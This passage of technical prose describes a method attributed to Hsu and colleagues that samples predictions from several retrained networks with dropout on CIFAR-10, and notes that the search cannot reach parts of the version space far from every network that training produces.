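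Hsu and colleagues suggest retraining a few times and then applying dropout to each resulting network. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 variants in total. When all the variants came from one trained network, the range of predicted probabilities reached about 0.5 for around 20% of images. With 20 variants from each of five networks, the share of images rose to about 50%. The five starting networks could also come from runs with randomised hyperparameters, but the search would still miss any part of the version space that is far from every network that training produces.
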